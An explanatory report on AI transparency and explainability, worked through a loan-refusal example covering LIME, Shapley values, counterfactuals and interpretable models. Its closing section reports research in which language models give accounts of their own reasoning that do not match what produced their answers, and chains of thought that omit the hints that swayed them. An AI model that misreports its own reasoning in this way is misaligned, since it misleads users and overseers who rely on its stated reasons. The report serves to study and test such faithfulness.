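# Explainability and transparency of AI systems as a basis for public trust

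## What transparency, explainability and trust mean

Governments, companies and international bodies want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and explainable, usually to build trust. They expect people to rely on AI more readily once they can see who built a system, how it works and why it produced a particular result. Computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and scholars of public administration all study the subject, but they do not always use these terms in the same way.

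A loan application illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a woman asks her bank for €15,000 to repair a roof. The bank runs her details through a model, which here means a program that has learned from past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to stop repaying. The model estimates her risk at 24 per cent, which is above the bank's limit of 20 per cent, so a clerk tells her that the bank has refused the loan. Four people might now each want different information.

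- The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank's data about her are correct, and what she could change before she applies again.
- The clerk needs to know when to depend on the score. Does the model do badly with people whose income varies from month to month? May he overrule it?
- A regulator cares less about this one refusal than about the pattern: error rates for different groups of applicants, how the bank tested the model before using it, and whether the records would let an inspector reconstruct a decision.
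- A journalist may not know that the bank uses a model at all. She needs that fact first, then the name of the company that sold it, the number of people it has turned down, and some means of checking what the bank tells her.

Most of what the journalist and the regulator want falls under transparency, which means that information about an AI system, its maker and its use is available to people outside the team that built it. The applicant wants something narrower, explainability, which is the capacity to give a person reasons for a system's output that the person can understand and use. Being able to use the reasons matters as much as understanding them. If the bank tells her that her "risk profile" was too high, she can understand the statement, but it gives her nothing she could correct or contest.

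Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. Some banks score applicants with a table that adds points for years in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment. This model is highly interpretable because a clerk could redo the sum on paper. A model that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees may predict defaults better, but nobody can hold its workings in mind.

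In practice, a bank can have one of these properties without the others. It can use a simple points table that is easy to interpret but keep it as a trade secret. It could also publish every number inside a complicated model without helping an applicant understand the decision. Or it could send her a clear and useful letter of reasons while telling the press and the public nothing.

### Why a system is opaque

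Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of the model itself. Each needs a different remedy, and much confusion in policy debates comes from using the remedy for one source to address another.

Companies and states keep AI systems secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Disclosure is the obvious remedy. Where it would make gaming easier, as it would if a bank published its exact fraud checks, a confidential inspection by an outside auditor can partly replace it. Disclosure alone is not enough for people who lack expertise, because most of the people a system affects can't read its code. Education helps, but slowly. In the meantime, people need explanations in plain language and intermediaries, such as specialist journalists,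 who can read the material for them.

Complexity is the hardest obstacle because even experts with full access may be unable to explain how a model works. One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person describing how to recognise an 8 would probably mention two loops, but the network does not break the task into parts like that, so inspecting its internal numbers does not produce a similar explanation. The options are to choose a simpler model, to probe the complicated one from outside and build an explanation afterwards, or to keep such models away from decisions where people are owed reasons. Opening the code, which is what people usually demand, does little here. The woman with the leaking roof may face all three obstacles at once, and removing the secrecy would still leave the other two.

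### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers most often start from a definition of trust from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. A slightly wider definition is convenient for AI: trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution when something is at stake.

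Cooperation and predictability can both look like trust without meeting this definition. People cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when they expect someone powerful to punish a betrayal. An applicant with no other bank to turn to may accept any terms and any scoring method, so her signature is poor evidence of what she thinks of them. Predictability is not enough either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict his behaviour perfectly, which is why they keep bad news from him. A model that turned down every self-employed applicant would be predictable in the same way.

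In a 1995 article, Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of earlier proposals about what makes one party trust another to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a bank may be good at predicting defaults but bad at handling complaints. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so most customers would not see integrity in a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs. The model also includes the trusting person's general propensity to trust others, which implies that two applicants could read the same disclosure and trust the bank to different degrees. Mayer and colleagues presented these ideas as propositions for later testing and reported no experiment.

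All three qualities, as the article uses them, are perceptions, and perceptions can be wrong. For policy, trustworthiness means the properties that make a system or institution deserve trust, whatever anyone believes about it. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill bases her criticism of the "rebuild trust" programme on this difference between being trusted and deserving trust. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) argued that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest, and that sensible people want to place their mistrust just as carefully. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him, but their trust was misplaced. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill describes the proper aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

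The objection matters in practice because the two sides benefit from trust differently. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* notes that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, whereas misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people in the business of duping others. A bank gains when customers trust its model, whether or not the model is good, but the customers gain only if it is good. A survey showing that trust in AI has risen is therefore good news for those who sell AI, but it is good news for everyone else only if that trust is well placed, which the survey does not test.

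It is less clear whether a person can trust the model itself, as distinct from the bank behind it. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting of their own volition, and it is odd to ask whether a scoring formula has good intentions. Engineers who study automation have mostly set this objection aside on empirical grounds. Lee and See (2004) report in their review, *Trust in Automation*, that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides how they use a machine when it is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it fully. This applies to the bank clerk, who cannot check the model's arithmetic and has customers waiting.

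Reliance is what the clerk does with the score, which may differ from what he says about trusting it. He might tell an interviewer that he distrusts computers and still follow every score, because overruling one means filling in a form. Lee and See describe two ways reliance can go wrong. In misuse, people depend on automation where its assumptions no longer hold. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, relied on a faulty navigation system and went off course until they ran aground. In disuse, people reject automation that would have helped them. For example, a clerk might ignore accurate warnings because he likes an applicant's manner, and the applicant may end up with a debt she cannot repay.

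Calibrated trust avoids both errors, because it is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 70 per cent of self-employed ones. A clerk with calibrated trust would usually accept its scores for the salaried and look again at those for the self-employed. Training that simply raised his confidence in the model would make him worse at checking the self-employed scores, and an average over all his decisions might hide the damage. Information about where the model fails would help him more than general reassurance.

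### Accountability

Suppose the bank's model treats the self-employed unfairly, and the bank says so in a long technical document on its website. The bank has been transparent, but it has not necessarily answered to anyone for the unfair treatment.

The bank in the loan case has not met the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration writing about the institutions of the European Union, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its answers, and an unfavourable judgment can have consequences for the actor. Here the bank is the actor, and the forum could be a financial regulator or a court. Bovens also counts a journalist as a possible forum, though the bank's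 obligation to a journalist is informal at best, and the only consequence a journalist can impose is bad publicity.

On this account, accountability requires transparency, since a forum without information has nothing to question. Transparency is not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Nobody is obliged to read a document addressed to the world at large, and those who do read it have no right to a reply. A bank could also be accountable to a regulator without informing the public, if it opened its model to the regulator in private and had to fix what the regulator found.

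Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because that distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. But he keeps the term broad. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress for people, sometimes because a parliament or a minister acts on what the ombudsman exposes. For AI, the stricter reading seems more useful because so much of what companies disclose is voluntary.

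### From disclosure to trust

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation published in 2024, is lawmakers' most ambitious attempt to connect these ideas. It sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety law.

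The European Commission says the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". One argument for the Act is that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. The Commission's statement, like many similar ones, relies on a causal chain of four steps, each of which depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

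1. The bank, or the company that made the model, releases information. This assumes that they have the relevant facts and release true ones. With a complex model they may not have them: the reasons in the applicant's letter could be a plausible story that has little to do with what moved her score. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.
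2. Someone outside finds the information and understands it. Here the chain needs a reader with time and training. An essay in the BBC series *A Point of View* doubts that one will usually turn up, since many people will not find the material, or will find it obscure, or will be unable to work out whether to believe it.
3. That person judges whether the system and its owner deserve trust. For this the information has to bear on ability, benevolence or integrity, and a good deal of disclosure does not. A list of the model's inputs says little about its accuracy and nothing about how the bank treats people who complain. Even an error rate needs a comparison, for instance with the clerks who made these decisions before.
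4. Trust or sanction follows. The applicant can act on her judgement only if another lender will have her, and a regulator can act only with legal powers and the staff to use them. The chain also takes for granted that people's trust follows their judgement of the evidence, when it might follow habit or the general reputation of banks.

If every step from disclosure to trust works as it should, disclosure will sometimes lower trust. A bank that reveals the failings of a poor model, for example, ought to lose customers. If trust rises after disclosure, people may have examined the evidence and found it good, or they may have skipped the two middle steps because the appearance of openness reassured them. Experimenters have tried to distinguish these explanations by varying whether the system deserves to be believed.

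Organisations can also earn well-placed trust through their conduct, while publishing little information. The essay *A Point of View* gives the example of a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked. Its customers learn something about the quality of the stock without inspecting it, because the promise would be expensive to keep if the stock were bad. A bank could similarly have a person review any refusal within a week and compensate applicants for its mistakes.

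Full transparency, if anyone achieved it, would reduce the need for trust. According to a lecture on the University of Cambridge's trust and technology site, "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust"; we need trust where there are no guarantees, and even checks on the untrustworthy depend on trust in whoever does the checking. Few loan applicants will read a model's documentation, so most will depend on a regulator, an auditor or a reporter who has read it, and will need some reason to think that this person is competent and honest.

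## How a single decision by a predictive model is explained

A lender can explain why it refused an applicant in one of two ways. It can use a model that people can read, so that the model's working is also the explanation, or it can use an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Hospitals face the same choice, and *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a 2026 article, reports that post-hoc methods dominate the clinical AI now in use. Both approaches suit models that turn a list of facts or an image into a score or a label. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which raises separate problems.

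### Models that people can read

Scorecards like the bank's points table are much older than machine learning. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes one from 1928 that predicted which prisoners would break the terms of their release. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". It was a bad model, but anybody who saw the table could tell what was wrong with it.

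An algorithm can now choose a scorecard's items and points from data. One such scorecard estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Its five items include one point for two or more earlier arrests, one point for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a risk of 50 per cent, and a total of 2 a risk of 73.1 per cent.

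A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rate was similar to that of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use for the same purpose and that takes in more than 130 factors. The algorithm that builds the list keeps it short by minimising the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

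An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a credit score might be f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments). The curves can bend, which lets the first missed payment lower the score more than the sixth. A clerk can still read each curve on its own, because the same number of missed payments has the same effect on the score whatever the applicant earns. For the same reason, a purely additive model cannot capture combinations, such as debt that counts for more once someone has missed payments.

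### One refusal in numbers

Suppose a lender uses a model that nobody can read and that responds to combinations of factors. Higher scores mean lower risk, and the pass mark is 52. An applicant scores 20 and is refused. To explain the result, the lender compares her with a reference applicant who scores 60 and differs from her in income, debt and record of missed payments. The lender can run the model on any mix of the two applicants' values for these three factors.

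| Features taken from the refused applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 60 |
| Income | 55 |
| Debt | 50 |
| Missed payments | 45 |
| Income and debt | 40 |
| Income and missed payments | 40 |
| Debt and missed payments | 30 |
| All three (the refused applicant) | 20 |

Her income lowers the score by 5 points (from 60 to 55) if the other two features are the reference applicant's, and by 10 points (from 30 to 20) if they are her own. There is therefore no single answer to how much her income counted. LIME and Shapley values nevertheless reduce the table to one number per feature. Both methods produce feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input a share of the credit or blame for an output.

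### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works with any model whose outputs the user can obtain. Even a very complicated model may behave almost like a straight line across cases close to the one being explained, and LIME uses this to explain single decisions. The procedure has five steps.

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words of an email, patches of an image or the entries on a loan form.
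2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing or replacing parts at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to these weighted results, usually a linear one with a limit on the number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of case x is

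$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where f is the opaque model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and π_x is the weighting by closeness. L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f on the nearby copies, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME picks the g with the smallest total.

For the loan, suppose that nearly all the weight falls on the applicant and on the three copies that each differ from her in one feature. Giving her the reference applicant's income raises her score from 20 to 30. Changing only her debt to the reference applicant's level raises it to 40, as does a clean payment record alone. The fitted line therefore attributes a loss of 10 points to income, 20 to debt and 20 to missed payments. LIME is designed to fit well only near the case it explains, and the same line predicts 70 for the reference applicant, whose actual score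 is 60.

Explaining a single prediction can expose a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of posts outside its training data. The explanation method LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier was relying on a coincidence in the data and would have failed elsewhere. Someone who knew the subject could easily spot this, but such faults are harder to spot when the features are, for example, blood values that all sound relevant.

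LIME's inventors acknowledged some limits. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch of the image explains the label. A model may also curve so sharply, even close to the case, that no straight line fits, although users can measure and report the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

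### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Shapley values divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the features are the players, and what they divide is the gap of 40 points between the two applicants. The share of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

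F is the full set of features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S take the refused applicant's values and the rest take the reference applicant's. The bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The fraction weights that change by the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With three features, a feature's effect has a weight of one third when it comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth in each of the two cases where it comes second. For missed payments this gives ⅓(45 − 60) + ⅙(40 − 55) + ⅙(30 − 50) + ⅓(20 − 40) = −17.5. This is also the average effect of missed payments over all six orders in which the features can be switched, one at a time, from the reference applicant's values to the refused applicant's.

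| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | −5 | −15 | −20 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | −5 | −20 | −15 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | −5 | −20 | −15 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | −10 | −15 | −15 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−7.5** | **−15** | **−17.5** |

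The three averages add up to −40, the whole gap. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME's line for the same applicant lacks it, because the losses it assigns to the features add up to 50 points. Lundberg and Lee also require that an absent feature get no share, and that a feature's share not shrink when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three requirements. In practice, SHAP software has to estimate these values, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty. The software also usually averages over many reference cases instead of using one.

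If the applicant corrected only her payment record, she would score 40, and the lender would refuse her again because the pass mark is 52. She might still conclude from the Shapley values that she should deal with her missed payments, since they rank first. The values are calculated correctly, but they divide up a gap of 40 points and do not take the pass mark into account.

### Counterfactual explanations

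A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), with European data protection law in mind. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received a loan if that income had been £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, none of which requires explaining how the model works internally.

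To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired score y′ and otherwise stays close to the real case x:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises missing the desired score, and d is the distance between the two cases. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough.

In the loan case, the table already shows that correcting both debt and missed payments would raise the applicant's score to 55, above the pass mark of 52, without any change to her income. Correcting one feature gives only 30 (income) or 40 (debt or missed payments). The other two pairs also fall short, with 45 for income and debt and 50 for income and missed payments. Since 55 is three points above the pass mark, a finer search might find that somewhat smaller changes are enough.

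This is more useful to her than the ranking, but how useful depends on facts outside the model. If the missed payments are an error in her file, she can have them removed, pay down her debt and apply again. If they are real, she cannot undo them, and matching the reference applicant's income and debt would still leave her at 45. It might then be best for her to wait until the missed payments no longer count.

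The search also depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the earlier grades, because they vary over a narrow range and changes to them look small. One student would have needed a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. When each feature was rescaled by its typical spread and the absolute differences were added up, the grades stayed fixed and only the exam score and sometimes race changed. For both black students in the examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white. This is absurd as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the prediction for those students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played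 no part.

Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the person to make. One applicant may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows which. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this by recommending that people receive several different counterfactuals. This gives people options, but each counterfactual still assumes that everything else stays constant, and someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house or borrow more.

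### Why attributions mislead

LIME and Shapley values give different explanations for the refused applicant. When LIME gives most weight to cases close to hers, debt and missed payments tie at 20 points each, while the Shapley values rank missed payments first. Both calculations are correct, but LIME estimates the effect of small changes from her actual position, while Shapley values average each feature's effect over every combination of her values and the reference applicant's.

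Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that explanation methods often disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data with twenty features than on COMPAS data with seven, and it tended to grow with model complexity. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches.

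When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives engineers a way to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This prevents some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

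The choice of reference matters just as much. Suppose the lender had compared the refused applicant with an accepted one who had the same income as her but the debt and payment record of the original reference. That person scores 55, still a pass. The gap to explain is now 35 points, and the Shapley values from the same table are −17.5 for debt, −17.5 for missed payments and zero for income. Missed payments now tie with debt instead of ranking first alone, and income no longer appears in the explanation, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Both references are defensible, so a lender that would rather not discuss income could choose the one that leaves it out.

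Attributions can also mislead about what a model would do if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

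The theorem concerns someone who looks at an attribution and tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that more income would raise the applicant's score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which a test gives the right answer when one or the other hypothesis is true. For flexible models such as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

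$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

A positive SHAP value does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a value of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. For example, if income is a model's only input, its SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. Two models can give her the same score and have the same average, even if one model's score rises with income around her level and the other's falls. Income then has the same SHAP value in both models, so nobody can tell from that value whether earning more would help her.

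The worst case may not be typical, and the problem does not arise for linear models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They then checked whether attributions revealed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

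They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the input moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The loan table is a small example of this approach, and its eight runs were enough to answer a question that could not be answered from the Shapley values. The lender or an auditor with access can run the model, but the applicant cannot.

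*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that attribution to single features fails even for extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated, but that attribution to groups of features can succeed. In the loan case, treating debt and missed payments as one group assigns −32.5 to the group and −7.5 to income, which at least directs attention to the combination that would have changed the decision. However, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists unstable explanations, inconsistent methods and limited fidelity to the underlying model as problems for hospitals.

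All of this can happen to a lender acting in good faith. A dishonest lender can also design a discriminatory model so that its explanations hide the discrimination, a weakness that Krishna and colleagues list as "fair washing".

### Is it better to use a readable model?

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, who has no way of knowing it.

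A substitute model can match a tool's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the tool arrived at them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Her argument does not settle whether the tool treated black defendants fairly.

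She also has practical reasons for preferring readable models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but some may not know it is missing, which they would see with a readable model. Long questionnaires also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

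The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP to explain complex models because such models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. If a readable credit model makes more mistakes, some people will get loans they cannot repay and others will be refused loans they could have managed, and a letter clearly explaining the decision does not compensate them.

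Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her co-workers instead submitted a readable additive model, which won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. She suggests that, in general, a finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a readable one.

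Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, the kind of data that lenders hold. It is weaker for images and sound, where she concedes that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference. For images, she points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's throat with that of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Several of her examples come from her own group, but she also cites comparisons by others, and the FICO result is hard to dismiss.

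Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that some readable models are less accurate, and want hospitals to decide case by case whether the loss is acceptable. They also recommend using a simple model whenever possible, and cite one for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate algorithms.

Rudin's weaker policy proposal would help settle such cases by requiring anyone who introduces a black box for an important decision to report how accurate a readable alternative is. The applicant's lender might then have to justify its opaque model by a gain in accuracy of, for example, half a percentage point. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box in certain high-stakes uses if a readable model performed equally well. She expects resistance to both because companies earn money from secret models and building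 a good readable one takes skilled people and time.

### Is testing enough?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticised post-hoc explanation on different grounds. They thought the available methods were too unreliable to explain decisions about individual patients. They called for rigorous testing on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, rather than for readable models, and warned against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

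A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Rudin prints maps for a photograph of a dog that look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". Such a map shows only where the influential pixels were, though a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney will naturally assume that the model recognised a kidney. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) mention the even more awkward finding that explanation methods can produce reassuring results for models that have had no training.

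Cinà and colleagues are not convinced by the comparison that supporters of testing often make between AI and medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work. But a complex model may be more like a radiography machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong. Cinà and colleagues also note that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients. An explanation that reveals an implausible model early could save the cost of a trial.

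Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital does not have to choose between testing a model thoroughly and explaining its outputs, because it can do both. In response to the doubts of Ghassemi and colleagues about individual patients, they say that the problem with the kidney is mostly a problem with images. A doctor cannot interpret a single pixel but can judge whether a patient's glucose level or body mass index ought to matter. Loan applications, like patient records, contain features that people can interpret, but this does not guarantee a useful explanation. The Shapley values in the loan case used such features and still pointed the applicant to a correction that would not have been enough.

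Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on other grounds. They argue that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. In their view, an explanation should help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. This is a reasonable standard, but SHAP did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on a very similar task. Counterfactuals meet the standard more easily, at least for the change they describe, because the search that finds them has already run the model on that change. Experiments have given mixed results on whether explanations help doctors or clerks make better decisions.

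Hatherley and colleagues give an example of why it matters whether a stated reason is the real one. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when he really fears for his own position. The budget may be a good reason, but a colleague who finds the money will still be turned down. The refused applicant would be in the same position if she spent a year repairing her payment record because of an attribution that did not reflect the model's real reason.

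Testing would not have protected her from that or from a mistake in her file. A validation study can show that a model is right about 95 applicants in 100, but not which five it gets wrong. If the lender gives her the facts it used and a counterfactual, she can at least check whether the missed payments were hers.

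## How language models explain themselves

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Suppose the applicant whose bank refused her a loan pastes the refusal letter into a chatbot, and the chatbot advises her not to appeal. Shapley values could divide a credit score among three inputs, but here the input is a whole letter and the output is several paragraphs. She can ask the chatbot why it gave that advice. She may also be able to read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. An examiner with access to the model itself could also analyse the activity inside it as it produced the advice.

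### Reasons given on request

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when they traced the model's internal activity, they found that it had used a different method (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

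Researchers attribute the mismatch between how a language model does arithmetic and how it explains it to training. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do arithmetic through automatic adjustments to its internal numbers. Nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the method. When asked why it gave an answer, the model produces something like what a person would plausibly say, which can be a correct description of how to add but not of how the model did it.

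The applicant is in a harder position, because she has no sum to check. The chatbot might justify its advice by saying that banks rarely reverse such refusals. She can look into whether that is true, but even if it is, it may have played no part in producing the advice. The advice could have come from her remark that she was tired of arguing with the bank. Without that remark, she might have received the opposite advice, with an equally fluent reason for it. The chatbot's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot works, regardless of how it affects her trust.

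### Testing the reasoning with hints

Chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before the answer and can build on it. Its original purpose was to improve answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that researchers found models did much better on complex problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, and that most work since has concentrated on performance. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. This training favors text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not the text records everything that influenced the answer.

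The usual test of faithfulness has four steps.

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to D.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the professor's opinion.

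The faithfulness rate is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. The tester does not need to understand how the model works, because she planted the cause herself.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

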